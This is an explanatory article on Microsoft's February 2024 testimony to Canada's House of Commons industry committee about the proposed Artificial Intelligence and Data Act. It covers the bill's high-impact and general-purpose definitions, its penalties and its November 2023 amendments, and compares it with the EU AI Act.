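# Microsoft's February 2024 testimony on Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

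## The bill and the hearing of 7 February 2024

On 7 February 2024, Amanda Craig and John Weigelt of Microsoft testified about Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) before the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (the industry committee). AIDA was Part 3 of Bill C-27, the Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022. Craig was senior director of public policy in Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, and Weigelt was chief technology officer of Microsoft Canada. Craig told the committee that Microsoft supported an AI law but wanted a narrower definition of high-impact AI and duties that varied with risk. She also asked members to rethink enforcement, including the criminal penalties, and to keep Canada's rules compatible with those of its trading partners.

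By the time of the hearing, there were two versions of AIDA. The government had tabled the first in June 2022. In November 2023 the minister responsible sent the committee a long set of amendments that would have replaced nearly all the bill's duties. The witnesses mostly discussed the amended version, but the penalties they objected to came from the original.

### AIDA as the government tabled it

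The government tabled Bill C-27 on 16 June 2022. Its first part would have enacted a new Consumer Privacy Protection Act, and its second would have created a tribunal to hear appeals under that act. The bill also contained AIDA, a separate law with 41 sections. The Library of Parliament's *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* explains that AIDA covered only the private sector, and only AI systems in international or interprovincial trade. It excluded federal government institutions, as well as products and services under the control of the defence minister or the heads of Canada's two main intelligence agencies.

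Most of the duties applied to "high-impact" systems. The tabled text, reproduced in AGORA's *Digital Charter Implementation Act 2022, Part 3 ("Artificial Intelligence and Data Act")* (2022), defined a high-impact system as one that "meets the criteria for a high-impact system that are established in regulations". No such regulations existed. In a March 2023 House debate recorded by openparliament.ca, one MP called this a tautology and asked when anyone would know what the bill meant. According to DLA Piper's *Canada releases companion paper on Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (2023), the government's companion paper of the same year listed factors such as the severity of possible harm, the scale of use, effects on human rights and whether people could opt out, but still left the definition to later regulations.

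Anyone who designed, developed, supplied or ran an AI system was "responsible" for it and had to assess whether it was high-impact. If it was, they had to set up measures to find and reduce risks of harm or biased output, monitor whether those measures worked, keep records, and notify the minister if the system caused or was likely to cause material harm. Anyone who supplied or ran the system also had to publish a plain-language description of it. "Harm" covered injury to a person's body or mind, damage to their property, and financial loss, with no minimum amount. "Biased output" meant, roughly, unjustified adverse treatment on a ground that the Canadian Human Rights Act prohibits, such as race or sex. Unlike the European Union's proposed AI Act, AIDA banned no type of AI system outright. *Comparison of key provisions in Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (Hearn and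 Young, 2022) pointed out this difference early on.

The tabled bill made the minister responsible for enforcement. If the minister had reasonable grounds to believe that a company had broken the rules, the minister could order it, at its own expense, to audit itself or hire an independent auditor. The minister could also order a company to stop using a high-impact system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. The bill let the minister appoint an official of the minister's department as AI and Data Commissioner, with only the powers that the minister delegated.

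### The penalties

AIDA had one administrative scheme and two sets of criminal offences. The maximum penalties for an offence depended on whether it was prosecuted on indictment, the Canadian procedure for more serious cases, or by summary conviction, the procedure for less serious ones. For a company, the maximum fine was the greater of a fixed amount and a percentage of its gross global revenues in the financial year before sentencing. Amounts below are in Canadian dollars.

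| Sections | Conduct | Maximum for a company | Maximum for an individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | Violations that regulations would specify | Left to regulations | Left to regulations |
| 30 | Breaching any duty in sections 6 to 12; obstructing or misleading the minister or an auditor | Indictment: $10 million or 3%. Summary: $5 million or 2% | Indictment: a fine at the court's discretion. Summary: $50,000 |
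| 38 to 40 | Knowingly using unlawfully obtained personal information for AI; releasing a system that causes serious harm, knowingly or recklessly; releasing one with intent to defraud | Indictment: $25 million or 5%. Summary: $20 million or 4% | Indictment: a fine at the court's discretion, prison for up to five years less a day, or both. Summary: $100,000, prison for up to two years less a day, or both |

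The section 29 penalties were meant to promote compliance "and not to punish", and the authorities could not pursue the same act both as a violation and as an offence. Section 30, unusually, made an ordinary failure of compliance, such as poor record-keeping, a criminal matter, although a company could avoid conviction by showing that it had exercised due diligence. Prison was possible only under section 40, where the prosecution had to prove a good deal more. For the offence of releasing a harmful system, it had to show that the accused knew that serious harm was likely, or was reckless about it, and that the harm then happened.

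None of these figures changed in November 2023. Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice (2023), in *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27*, merged the amendments into the tabled text for the law firm Deeth Williams Wall, and sections 29, 30 and 38 to 40 come through intact. But section 30 punished breaches of "sections 6 to 12", and the amendments rewrote all of those sections. Every new duty would therefore have come with the old criminal fines attached. (The rewrite also left a loose end: the offence of obstruction still applied to people carrying out a "regulated activity", a term the amendments deleted.)

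### The November 2023 amendments

The minister, François-Philippe Champagne, told the committee in September 2023 that he was considering changes to the bill. Members asked for the drafts, and he sent an overview on 3 October. Fasken's *Bill C-27* (2023) reported that the full text followed on 28 November. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada prepared the covering letter and a guide to the changes. In the letter, Champagne wrote that companies and parliamentarians had asked most consistently for more clarity, and he urged the committee to pass the bill without delay.

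The largest change concerned scope. A high-impact system would now be one with at least one intended use that "may reasonably be concluded to fall within a class of uses" in a schedule to the act. The schedule had seven classes:

1. Decisions about employment, including recruitment, pay, promotion and dismissal.
2. Decisions about whether an individual receives a service, what type, at what cost and with what priority.
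3. Processing biometric information to identify people, or to assess their behaviour or state of mind. Confirming someone's identity with their consent did not count.
4. Moderating content on online platforms, including search engines and social media, or deciding how prominently to show it.
5. Health care and emergency services, apart from medical devices, which Health Canada already regulated.
6. Use by courts and administrative bodies in deciding about a person who is a party to a case.
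7. Helping police and other peace officers to do law enforcement work.

The department linked the employment and services classes to the right to equality in the Canadian Human Rights Act, and gave as an example "red-lining", withholding services from people because of the neighbourhood they live in. It conceded that bias in online content systems might do no immediate damage to anyone's health or livelihood, but included these systems because of their cumulative effect on what people see and can say. AIDA exempted government institutions, but the department included the last two classes because private companies, which AIDA would bind, build many of the systems that courts and police use.

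Cabinet (formally, the Governor in Council) could add, change or delete classes by regulation, without a new act of Parliament. Section 36.1 required Cabinet to consider the risk of adverse effects on individuals, society and the economy; how severe and widespread those effects would be; the circumstances of the people affected; and whether another law already regulated the use adequately.

The amendments also added general-purpose systems, a category that was not in the tabled bill. These were AI systems built to serve, or to be adapted to serve, "many purposes and activities" across many fields, including ones their developers had not foreseen. The definition had no threshold of size, capability or risk. If a system was both general-purpose and high-impact, both sets of duties applied.

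### What suppliers and operators would have had to do

The tabled bill put the same core duties on everyone "responsible" for a high-impact system. AI developers objected that this could make them answerable for what happened after a customer took over the system. The amendments divided the duties between the person who makes a system available (the supplier) and the person who manages its operations (the operator), though one company could be both.

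Take software that ranks job applicants, a high-impact use under the first class. Before releasing it for the first time, the supplier would have had to, under section 10:

1. assess the adverse impacts that could follow from the intended use and from any other reasonably foreseeable use;
2. set up measures to assess and reduce the resulting risks of harm or biased output;
3. test whether those measures worked;
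4. build in the features for human oversight that regulations called for;
5. ensure that the system performed reliably, including in adverse or unusual conditions;
6. check that any machine learning model inside it met the act's standards for data and bias, and came with a model card (a document describing the model);
7. take any further measures that regulations added;
8. write an operating manual, and give it to whoever would run the system.

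Section 9 set fewer requirements for a company that supplied only the model for such a system: measures on training data and bias, and the model card.

The operator's duties, in section 11, began once the system was running. The operator had to manage the risks of actual use, test the safeguards, keep humans overseeing the system, give users a way to comment on its performance, and publish a plain-language account of how it was being used. If there were reasonable grounds to believe that the supplier had skipped a step, the operator had to make sure it was done. If there was reason to suspect that the system had caused serious harm, or that the safeguards against such harm were failing, the operator had to investigate. If the suspicion proved right, the operator had to shut the system down until better safeguards were in place, report to the Commissioner, and notify the Commissioner again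 when restarting it. The department meant this to include near misses, where only luck had prevented the harm.

Section 7 began with much the same requirements for the supplier of a general-purpose system, which had to assess the foreseeable impacts, reduce the risks, test the safeguards and provide for human oversight. It omitted the reliability requirement but added several others. The supplier needed measures on the data used in development and a plain-language description of the system's capabilities, limitations and risks. If the system generated text, images, audio or video, the supplier had to make "best efforts" to ensure that the public could recognise the output as AI-generated, unaided or with free software. The department chose that standard because watermarking was still unreliable. A qualified outsider also had to assess whether the supplier had done all of this before release.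 Section 10 required no such third-party assessment, so on this point the amendments were stricter for the supplier of a general-purpose system than for the supplier of software that screens job applicants.

Operators of general-purpose systems had nearly the same duties as operators of high-impact ones, including the duty to shut down the system and report after serious harm. They did not, however, have to collect user feedback or publish an account of how the system was being used.

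For both kinds, suppliers and operators had to keep records and maintain a written accountability framework that set out who was responsible for what, how staff should handle risks and data, and what training they needed. The framework had to reflect the size of the business and the risks of the system. A modified system counted as a new one if the change altered its risks or could weaken its safeguards, so a company that substantially reworked someone else's general-purpose system could have needed its own third-party assessment.

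The operator of an AI system that was neither high-impact nor general-purpose would have had just one of these duties. Section 6 would have required the operator to tell people that they were communicating with an AI system wherever they could reasonably mistake it for a human.

Much of the bill's detail was still missing because it repeatedly required duties to be met "in accordance with the regulations", which the government had not yet written. The government could set different rules for different categories of system, and the department said it intended the effort required to be proportionate to the risk.

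### The Commissioner's powers

Critics of the tabled bill had also complained that it gave the minister too much power and that one department would both promote and police the AI industry. The amendments moved investigations to the AI and Data Commissioner. Under section 13, the Commissioner could order a company to hand over its accountability framework and recommend corrections. Under section 14, the Commissioner could demand a company's own assessment of whether its system was high-impact or general-purpose, and then had to state in writing, with reasons, whether it was correct.

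Under section 15, the Commissioner could require an audit if there were reasonable grounds to believe that a company had broken the rules or was likely to. The tabled bill had covered only past breaches. The Commissioner could carry out the audit, order the company to do it, or order the company to pay for an independent auditor. During an audit, the Commissioner could enter any place other than a home, use the computers there, copy data, remove material and test AI systems. The Commissioner could also enter remotely over a network. Remote entry to a place not open to the public required the knowledge of the owner or person in charge and could last no longer than the audit needed. The Commissioner could demand documents even if they contained personal or confidential business information.

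The Commissioner was only partly separate from the minister. The Commissioner remained an official of the department, and the minister could still order a company to fix a breach or withdraw a system. The minister could also ask for an audit, but the Commissioner had to refuse in writing if there were no reasonable grounds.

### The hearing

The industry committee had been responsible for Bill C-27 since 24 April 2023, and this was its 109th meeting of the parliamentary session. The chair, the Liberal MP Joël Lightbound, had four of the largest AI companies on a single panel. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Minutes of Proceedings* (2024) list the witnesses:

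- Amazon Web Services: Nicole Foster
- Google: Jeanette Patell, Will DeVries and Tulsee Doshi
- Meta: Rachel Curran
- Microsoft: Amanda Craig and John Weigelt

Each company had five minutes for an opening statement, and Microsoft went last. Google divided its time between the privacy proposals and AIDA, while the other three discussed only AIDA. Conservative, Liberal, Bloc Québécois and New Democratic MPs then asked questions until the meeting ended at 7:22 p.m. Craig gave Microsoft's statement and most of its answers.

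The first questioner, the Conservative Rick Perkins, asked whether the government had consulted any of the companies before it tabled the bill. Foster, Curran and Craig said no, and Patell said not to her knowledge. Craig added that Microsoft had since given the government its views, including proposed amendments along the lines of her opening statement.

The committee had not yet adopted any of the minister's amendments. In the exchange with Perkins, Curran described what the amendments would do "if accepted by this committee", and said that Meta's concern was with them and not with the original text (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence*, 2024). The members could still accept the minister's wording, change it, or go back to the bill of June 2022.

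## What Microsoft asked the committee to change

Craig told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that Canada had been a leader in proposing a framework for AI and that parts of the bill were a helpful foundation. According to the committee's transcript, her main objection was that AIDA regulated low-risk and high-risk systems in much the same way. Her three requests concerned the definition of high-impact AI, the duties for each level of risk, and enforcement.

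Craig offered to send the committee a written submission with detailed recommendations. Searches did not find one, though Microsoft may have filed it. The company's fullest known written statement on AIDA is a paper it released on 29 November 2023, the day after Champagne sent the committee the full text of his amendments. In the post announcing it, Microsoft's *AI in Canada* (2023), the company called the bill "a crucial step in responsible regulation". The paper describes AIDA as tabled and leaves out the new duties for general-purpose systems, which Craig criticized most when he testified ten weeks later.

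### The cost of covering low-risk AI

Craig gave two examples of the problem. Under AIDA, she said, AI that decides whether to approve a mortgage would face the same obligations as AI that plans package delivery routes, and a restaurant chain's system for managing inventory and reducing food waste would face the same requirements as facial recognition. A wrong mortgage decision can deprive a family of a home, which is far more serious than the time and fuel wasted on a bad delivery route.

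She argued that treating these systems alike would make people less safe. Businesses have limited money, time and skilled staff. If the law makes them assess low-risk general-purpose systems and pay for third-party audits, they have less left for the systems most likely to hurt someone, or for developing new safety measures. A broad law could therefore protect Canadians less well than a narrow one, even if every company obeyed it. She accepted the government's aim of reducing harm and disputed only the means.

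The argument depends on companies spending what they saved on making riskier systems safer. Craig offered no evidence that they would and gave no figures for the cost of compliance, although Foster of Amazon Web Services said that some risk assessments cost millions of dollars. The argument also fits some businesses better than others. A bank that uses AI both to approve mortgages and to sort its mail could move staff from the mail system to the mortgage system, but a restaurant chain that uses AI only to order vegetables has no riskier system to move staff to.

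The Conservative MP Bernard Généreux asked whether strict rules could undermine research and development in Canada. Craig replied that the bill's breadth could dampen innovation and make businesses, especially small and medium-sized ones, reluctant to adopt AI at all, because they might doubt that they could meet the requirements. She said this could make both the businesses and the country less competitive.

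An exchange with Perkins showed that Craig was most worried about how broadly the amendments defined general-purpose AI. He described a seafood company in his riding that used AI to tell surf clams from scallops and to work out how to position them for machine shucking. He said the system would count as general-purpose if other companies bought it, and asked whether any AI would fall outside that definition. Craig said that this was her point. The "low-risk systems" in her statement were ones the amendments called general-purpose, a category so broad that it could cover a large share of AI technology. A company could face the requirements even if it used the technology only for low-risk tasks.

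### Microsoft's test for high-risk AI

When the Liberal MP Francesco Sorbara asked how to separate high-impact from low-impact systems, Craig described how Microsoft does it internally. The company gives closer review to what it calls sensitive uses, which fall into three categories:

- systems that affect a person's opportunities or the course of their life, such as their access to work or education, or their legal status;
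- systems that affect physical or psychological safety, such as those in critical infrastructure or those that vulnerable people might use;
- systems that affect human rights.

Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, gave a more exact version in Microsoft's paper *AI in Canada*. Microsoft reviews a system if its foreseeable use or misuse could have a "consequential impact" on someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict or undermine human rights. Crampton wrote that the company set up this process because it could not write complete rules in advance for so many different uses. Microsoft has kept the three categories since. Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a later report under a G7 scheme, explains that teams working on a sensitive use must notify the company's Office of Responsible AI and take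 additional governance steps.

Craig suggested that a law could similarly use categories like these to determine which systems to treat as higher-risk. Legislators could then name specific uses, such as education and employment, where they were ready to. She acknowledged that some of AIDA's high-impact classes already reflected this thinking.

The schedule in the November 2023 amendments lists areas of use, so it covers any system that helps decide whether someone receives a service, however trivial the decision. Microsoft's test depends instead on how much the decision could matter to the person. Weigelt said an insurance underwriter had told him that about 10% of its claims were "silly and simple", and that it used AI for those and left the rest to people. He asked whether even the simple claims would count as a high-impact use because the system was adjudicating claims. He wanted more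 work on the definitions, perhaps based on principles, and a closer look at how businesses use these tools.

But Microsoft's test would not always be narrower than the schedule. Bloc Québécois MP Jean-Denis Garon asked where disinformation and electoral interference fitted into the three categories. Craig answered that the risk of disinformation could certainly fit, either as psychological harm or as an effect on human rights. If so, the test could cover many of the content moderation systems in the schedule's fourth class, which Meta wanted the committee to remove. Neither Craig nor Weigelt named a class that Microsoft wanted to delete.

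When the Liberal MP Iqwinder Gaheer asked how to regulate such a fast-moving field, Craig said that the government should be able to add high-risk uses to the schedule over time. But she wanted each addition to go through the same risk analysis and meet the same threshold as the uses already listed. The factors that section 36.1 required Cabinet to consider partly met this condition, but they did not set a minimum level of risk for new classes.

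### Compliance and penalties

Gaheer also asked whether the amendments were specific enough for Microsoft to plan its compliance. Craig said they provided a high-level structure and that she expected more detail when the government implemented the law. She found the audit power less specific than the rest and wanted the government to explain how a company could show that it had met the requirements.

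She presented this as a bigger problem for others than for Microsoft, which had been working on its internal governance of AI for seven years. It already had a Responsible AI Standard, a set of goals and requirements for its product teams on matters such as reducing bias. According to Crampton, nearly 350 Microsoft employees worked on responsible AI in 2023, 129 of them full-time. Craig pointed out that many organisations had not spent as much time on the issue or did not have the same resources, and said that more certainty about how to comply would be of great value. (Curran, of Meta, told the committee that Craig was "being very diplomatic", and went on to criticise the bill more bluntly.)

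Craig spoke only briefly about the criminal penalties, saying they were unlike anything in the other countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies. The Conservative MP Brad Vis asked the witnesses whether they knew of any other AI law with fines of up to 5% of global revenue, the maximum in section 40. Craig said no, "especially for the criminal provisions".

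Craig did not tell the committee which offences Microsoft wanted to remove, or what should replace them. A company could reasonably oppose the criminal fines for ordinary compliance failures in section 30 and still accept the more serious offences in sections 38 to 40, but she did not indicate whether this was Microsoft's position. *AI in Canada* did not mention criminal penalties, although they had been in the bill since June 2022.

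### Compatibility with other countries' rules

Craig supported all three requests with an argument for interoperability. She said AIDA was out of step with the approaches of some of Canada's largest trading partners, including the United States, the EU, the United Kingdom and Japan. She cited a comparison by the Canadian law firm Osler, which she said gave 11 examples of AIDA going further than the EU's AI Act. Companies would have to meet these extra requirements for Canada alone, and businesses using lower-risk AI could face a heavier burden there than anywhere else in the world. She argued that this would not make Canadians any safer.

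Perkins asked how Canada's rules could be compatible with those of countries that had no AI legislation. Curran and Foster answered, but Craig did not. Microsoft's paper contained a possible answer in a chapter by Brad Smith, the company's vice chair and president. Smith pointed to frameworks that did not depend on legislation, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and ISO/IEC 42001, a forthcoming international standard on how organisations should manage AI. Microsoft had committed to implementing the American framework and said that it would follow relevant international standards.

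Smith also wanted countries to recognise each other's safety checks, so that a system certified as safe in one country could qualify as safe in another. He compared this to aviation, where common safety standards mean that airlines don't have to refit a plane halfway between Brussels and New York. The scope of AIDA mattered to this argument because mutual recognition works only if countries check roughly the same things. If Canada required an assessment of software that other countries left unregulated, the supplier would have no foreign certificate to show.

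### What Microsoft told the European Union

Microsoft had made much the same case in Europe, where negotiators were finishing the AI Act. In *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally*, Smith (2023) supported the act's approach to high-risk systems, including its requirements for risk management, testing and monitoring after release. He also supported telling people when they were dealing with an AI system and making AI-generated content easy to identify.

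Smith proposed separate rules for foundation models, which are large models that are trained on huge amounts of data, can perform many tasks, and can serve as the base for many products. He wanted obligations to apply to "a defined class of highly capable foundation models" and to vary with the risk of the model. The Canadian paper repeated his sentence almost word for word five months later. Both papers drew on *Governing AI*, a blueprint Microsoft published in May 2023.

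Microsoft asked Canada and the European Union to divide duties in the same way. Companies that put AI to high-risk uses would have duties based on those uses, and developers of the most capable models would have duties based on the models themselves. A general-purpose system that was neither highly capable nor put to a high-risk use would be exempt from both sets of duties. The November 2023 amendments had no such exemption.

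Microsoft had proposed stricter rules than AIDA's for the most capable models. The Canadian paper called for safety and security requirements before release, followed by a licence to deploy the model, and only in a licensed data centre. AIDA did not require licences for models or data centres. The paper also called for "safety brakes", fail-safe mechanisms for AI that controls critical infrastructure such as electrical grids, and suggested requiring operators to test these systems regularly. At the hearing, Craig asked the committee to relax some of AIDA's rules but mentioned neither the licensing proposal nor the safety brakes.

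Microsoft and Google also argued against EU proposals to regulate general-purpose AI, according to a Time report citing the transparency group Corporate Europe Observatory. Lobbyists claimed that general-purpose AI became dangerous only when someone applied it to a high-risk use. Craig made a similar argument in Ottawa, but the claim is hard to reconcile with Smith's paper, which accepted duties on the most capable models whatever their use. However, Time did not attribute the claim to Microsoft in particular, and a company can oppose rules for all general-purpose AI while accepting them for a few models.

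At the end of the hearing, Perkins asked whether the bill should let the government regulate AI based on computing power. Weigelt advised against it. He noted that the EU had proposed such a measure, but said that small language models were developing quickly and that open-source developers were building very powerful ones. A threshold based on computing power could miss a small model with dangerous abilities, so he wanted the government to look at what models could do. This matched Microsoft's preference for a class defined by capability. That approach would require reliable tests of capability, and Weigelt did not suggest any. Microsoft had acknowledged this gap in its paper and promised to work with others on new standards for highly capable models.

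### Deepfakes, voluntary codes and the pace of the bill

Microsoft did not think AIDA should deal with every harm from AI. When the Conservative MP Ryan Williams raised deepfakes, Craig suggested changing the Criminal Code or using the government's forthcoming online harms legislation. When he also raised copyright, she said the law should allow AI to spread knowledge and support new creative work while protecting creators, and mentioned that Microsoft had responded to a government consultation. In what appears to be that response, Microsoft and its software platform GitHub asked for an explicit exception allowing anyone with lawful access to copyright-protected works to analyse them by computer.

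The Liberal MP Ryan Turnbull asked whether the companies had adopted Canada's voluntary code of conduct for advanced generative AI. Craig replied that Microsoft was focusing on a global code through the G7. He did not say whether Microsoft had signed the Canadian code, though *AI in Canada* had praised it as a sign of early leadership and a useful interim measure until AIDA took effect.

Turnbull also asked whether Parliament needed to act quickly. Craig said that it should move quickly on amendments "but also deliberately", and consult other industries, because the bill would affect businesses across the economy. Weigelt chaired a working group on AI in the Canadian Forum for Digital Infrastructure Resilience, which the industry department had created. He said the group's members were struggling to apply AIDA's definitions to critical infrastructure, and he wanted the committee to hear from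 agriculture, water and manufacturing businesses.

Some members doubted that the companies wanted a law. The New Democrat Brian Masse said Parliament had to choose between trusting a somewhat vague bill and trusting the industry, perhaps for five years or more. He reminded Craig that Microsoft had agreed to pay US$3 million over sales to sanctioned buyers, and US$20 million to settle American charges that it had violated children's privacy online. Craig said she did not have the expertise to discuss the first case and would follow up on the second. She told him Parliament could still move the bill forward quickly if it changed the approach to high-impact systems and the requirements for general-purpose or lower-risk ones.

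Near the end, Garon raised the suspicion more directly. The witnesses said they supported regulation and wanted quick action, yet they criticized the bill and, by his count, had suggested changes to a long list of other laws. He asked whether this was a clever way of saying they wanted no regulation, and Foster denied it. Généreux told the chair that Craig seemed to want to add something, but Garon's time had run out, and the chair moved on.

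## Whether Microsoft's claims about the bill were right

Craig told the committee that AIDA regulated low-risk and high-risk AI in much the same way, that its criminal penalties were unlike any in the OECD, and that it went further than the European Union's AI Act. She was right that the rules for general-purpose systems took little account of risk, and largely right about criminal liability. But her examples were weaker than her general point, and the EU law was stricter than AIDA in several respects, including its maximum fines.

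### Whether AIDA treated low and high risk alike

Under the November 2023 amendments, an AI system was subject to more than minimal requirements only if it was general-purpose or had an intended use in one of the schedule's seven classes. The table compares Craig's four examples and the seafood sorter Perkins described against those classes. It assumes that a company built each system only for the job described, so none was general-purpose.

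| System | High-impact? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage approval | Yes | It decides whether an individual receives a service |
| Facial recognition | Usually | It identifies people from biometric information, though confirming identity with consent was exempt |
| Package routing | Arguable | It may set the priority of services to individuals |
| Restaurant inventory | No | It makes no decision about a person and fits no other class |
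| Clam and scallop sorter | No | Same as for the inventory system |

Package routing is the hard case, because the bill's wording and its stated purpose point to different answers. The services class covered AI used "in matters relating to" the "prioritization of the services to be provided to individuals". Delivery is a service, many recipients are individuals, and the software determines who gets a parcel first, so the wording seems to cover it. But Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada justified the class as a protection against discrimination, and ordering stops by distance and traffic does not discriminate between people in that sense. Using the same program to choose which neighbourhoods got same-day delivery might. A courier company could not have settled the question from the text, and the bill required the Commissioner to give a view only after ordering a company to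 submit its own assessment.

Craig's restaurant example fails if the chain uses software built only to track stock. Such a program fits no class and does one job in one field, so the bill would have attached almost no duties to it, let alone the same ones as facial recognition. The seafood sorter is similar. Perkins thought it would count as general-purpose once other companies bought it, and Craig did not correct him, but the definition depended on how many fields and purposes a system had, not how many customers.

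The answer could change if the restaurant chain built its inventory tool on a general-purpose system, such as a chatbot. The amendments did not clearly separate a general-purpose system from the products that companies build on it, so it is unclear whether a tool that only counts tomatoes would have been general-purpose because its underlying technology could also write poetry. If so, the chain could have been its operator, with nearly the same duties as the operator of a facial recognition system.

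*Federal legislation to protect Canadians against AI harms could stifle innovation* (Lowey, 2024) reports a similar example that Michael Fekete, a partner at the law firm Osler, gave at a webinar. He said that a law firm that fine-tuned a general-purpose model, or trained it further on the firm's own data, might become responsible for managing the system and have to arrange third-party audits. The text partly supports him. An operator had to arrange the third-party assessment only if there were reasonable grounds to believe that nobody had done it. But a substantially changed system counted as a new one, and a firm that made the changes itself would know that nobody had assessed the new version.

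At the same webinar, Melika Carroll of the Toronto AI developer Cohere said that every change to a model would require some kind of third-party audit. She exaggerated, though perhaps not by much. Under section 8.1, a changed system counted as new if, among other things, its plain-language description was "no longer accurate". Even adding a useful feature could meet that test.

Foster gave a better example than any of Craig's of a trivial use that would count as high-impact. In her opening statement to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, she asked whether autocorrect would be high-impact when a police officer used it to fill in a traffic ticket. The schedule's class for police work had no exception for trivial help, so ticketing software with built-in autocorrect would probably have been covered.

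The department answered that duties would grow with risk. In its guide to the amendments, it accepted that risk could vary within a class and promised that a low-risk use would need "correspondingly minimal mitigation effort". The amendments gave this some support. They required accountability frameworks to reflect risk, allowed regulations to vary by category of system, and required the Commissioner to consider the nature and size of businesses when enforcing the law. A company whose system poses few risks also has little to do to meet a duty to reduce them.

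But the amendments did not excuse low-risk systems in a listed class, such as the ticketing software, from any of the steps. Regulations would have determined how much work each step took. The technology lawyer Sookman (2023) objected in *Analyzing AIDA 2.0* that the bill contained no principles to guide those regulations. Whether the rules would be proportionate therefore depended heavily on what a future government wrote.

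Craig's strongest argument was about third-party assessment, which section 7(1)(i) required for every general-purpose system but section 10 did not require for any high-impact system. The supplier of a general chatbot that people mostly used for recipes would have needed an outside assessor, while the supplier of software that approved mortgages would have faced an audit only if the Commissioner had grounds to order one.

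Section 7 required outside checks on every system that met the definition of a general-purpose system, but the department's arguments justify them only for systems with very many users or unusual abilities. The department argued that general-purpose systems posed risks to society as a whole, such as disinformation, and that their suppliers encouraged people to use them in unanticipated ways. A supplier of mortgage software, by contrast, knows what the software is for and can test it for that purpose.

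The outside assessment also didn't have to cover all of a supplier's duties. If a supplier intended a general-purpose system for mortgage decisions, the duties in sections 7 and 10 both applied, but the assessor had to check only those in section 7. So nobody outside the company had to confirm that the system met section 10's requirement to perform reliably. Cabinet could have fixed this by regulation, because section 10 also required suppliers to take any further measures that regulations prescribed.

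### Whether the penalties were unlike any other

The exchange about penalties mixed up how large the fines were with whether they were criminal. When Vis raised AIDA's maximum fine of 5% of global revenue, Foster said she knew of no jurisdiction with "such stringent fines or penalties", and the other three companies gave similar answers.

In fact, the EU's AI Act set a higher maximum fine than AIDA. The member states' ambassadors had endorsed its final text five days before the hearing. Under Article 99, a company that uses a banned type of AI faces a fine of up to €35 million (about $50 million at the time) or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. For breaches of most other duties, the maximum is €15 million or 3%, the same percentage as in section 30 of AIDA. Craig and Curran used the European act as their benchmark elsewhere in the hearing, although it was not yet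 law. The European Parliament passed it on 13 March 2024, according to Fogler Rubinoff's *5 Things Canadian Businesses Should Know About The New EU Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

AIDA's fines could have been much harsher than the EU's for small companies. The EU's act caps a small or medium-sized company's fine at a fixed sum or a percentage of its revenue, whichever is lower, but AIDA used the higher amount for every company. A start-up with revenue of $2 million that failed to keep proper records could have been fined up to $10 million under AIDA, compared with 3% of its revenue, or $60,000, under the European formula. This difference would have supported Craig's argument about small businesses, but she did not mention it.

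Craig objected specifically to criminal liability, and AIDA did differ from the EU's act on this point. The EU's act provides for administrative fines, which regulators in most member states can impose without a criminal prosecution. Section 30 of AIDA made a breach of any of its main duties an offence. Gilbert + Tobin's *Canada becomes latest jurisdiction to propose AI-specific regulation* distinguished the fines for such breaches from AIDA's "general offences". These are easier to defend, since recklessly causing serious harm is often a crime whatever the technology.

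Still, Craig had very few laws to compare AIDA with. Fogler Rubinoff described the EU's act as the first comprehensive AI law in a liberal democracy, and it was not yet in force in February 2024. AIDA's approach was less unusual by Canadian standards. The Canada Consumer Product Safety Act, for example, makes most breaches an offence and allows prison sentences for them, while section 30 of AIDA did not allow prison sentences.

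Later laws have mostly followed the approach Craig preferred. Japan's 2025 AI law has no penalties for companies, and South Korea's, in force since January 2026, relies on small administrative fines for compliance failures. Italy is the main exception. Its Law 132 of 2025 made it a crime to harm someone by spreading a deepfake of them without their consent, punishable by one to five years in prison. This offence covers people who misuse AI, whereas section 30 covered companies that failed to comply. But the Italian law also authorised the government to create offences for failing to adopt safety measures for AI systems when the failure endangers life, public safety or national security. Canada is therefore no longer the only country to have proposed criminal penalties for AI suppliers, although Italy's proposal requires a concrete danger and section 30 did not.

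### Whether AIDA went further than the EU

Craig's evidence that AIDA went further than the European law was Osler's comparison, which gave 11 examples. Searches did not find the comparison itself, but Lowey reported that it listed about a dozen important differences, and quoted its conclusion that AIDA would regulate "a substantially broader range of AI systems and machine learning models". Fekete emphasised that AIDA had no minimum level of risk for high-impact systems. A direct comparison of the two texts supports him on this, but also shows that the European law was stricter in some places.

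| Issue | AIDA with the November 2023 amendments | EU AI Act as passed in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | None | Several, including some kinds of social scoring |
| Trivial uses in a listed area | No exemption | Exempt if they pose no significant risk, unless they profile people |
| Decisions about services | Any service to an individual | Specified services, such as credit, public benefits, and life and health insurance |
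| Moderating and ranking online content | High-impact | Not listed as high-risk in general; a separate law covers online platforms |
| Critical infrastructure, education and migration | No classes of their own | Specified uses are high-risk |
| General-purpose AI | The same core duties for all systems, with third-party assessment | Basic duties for most models and more for the most powerful, with no general third-party assessment |
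| Government bodies | Federal institutions exempt | Mostly covered |

The second and third rows explain much of Osler's concern. The European exemption covers AI that does only a narrow procedural task, which would probably include autocorrect on a traffic ticket. The exemption is also relevant to Weigelt's insurance underwriter, who used AI only for simple claims. AIDA's services class would probably have covered that system, but a tool that settles small car insurance claims is not on the European list, which covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. McCarthy Tétrault's *Governing AI à l'européenne* similarly found that the EU's act defined AI broadly but reserved its main obligations for a subset of systems.

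The comparison also favours Craig on general-purpose AI. In the EU, suppliers of most general-purpose models have to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Only models with "systemic risk" also require safety evaluations and steps to reduce that risk. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than a set amount of computation. Weigelt advised against this sort of measure, but it produced the separate tier for powerful models that Microsoft wanted.

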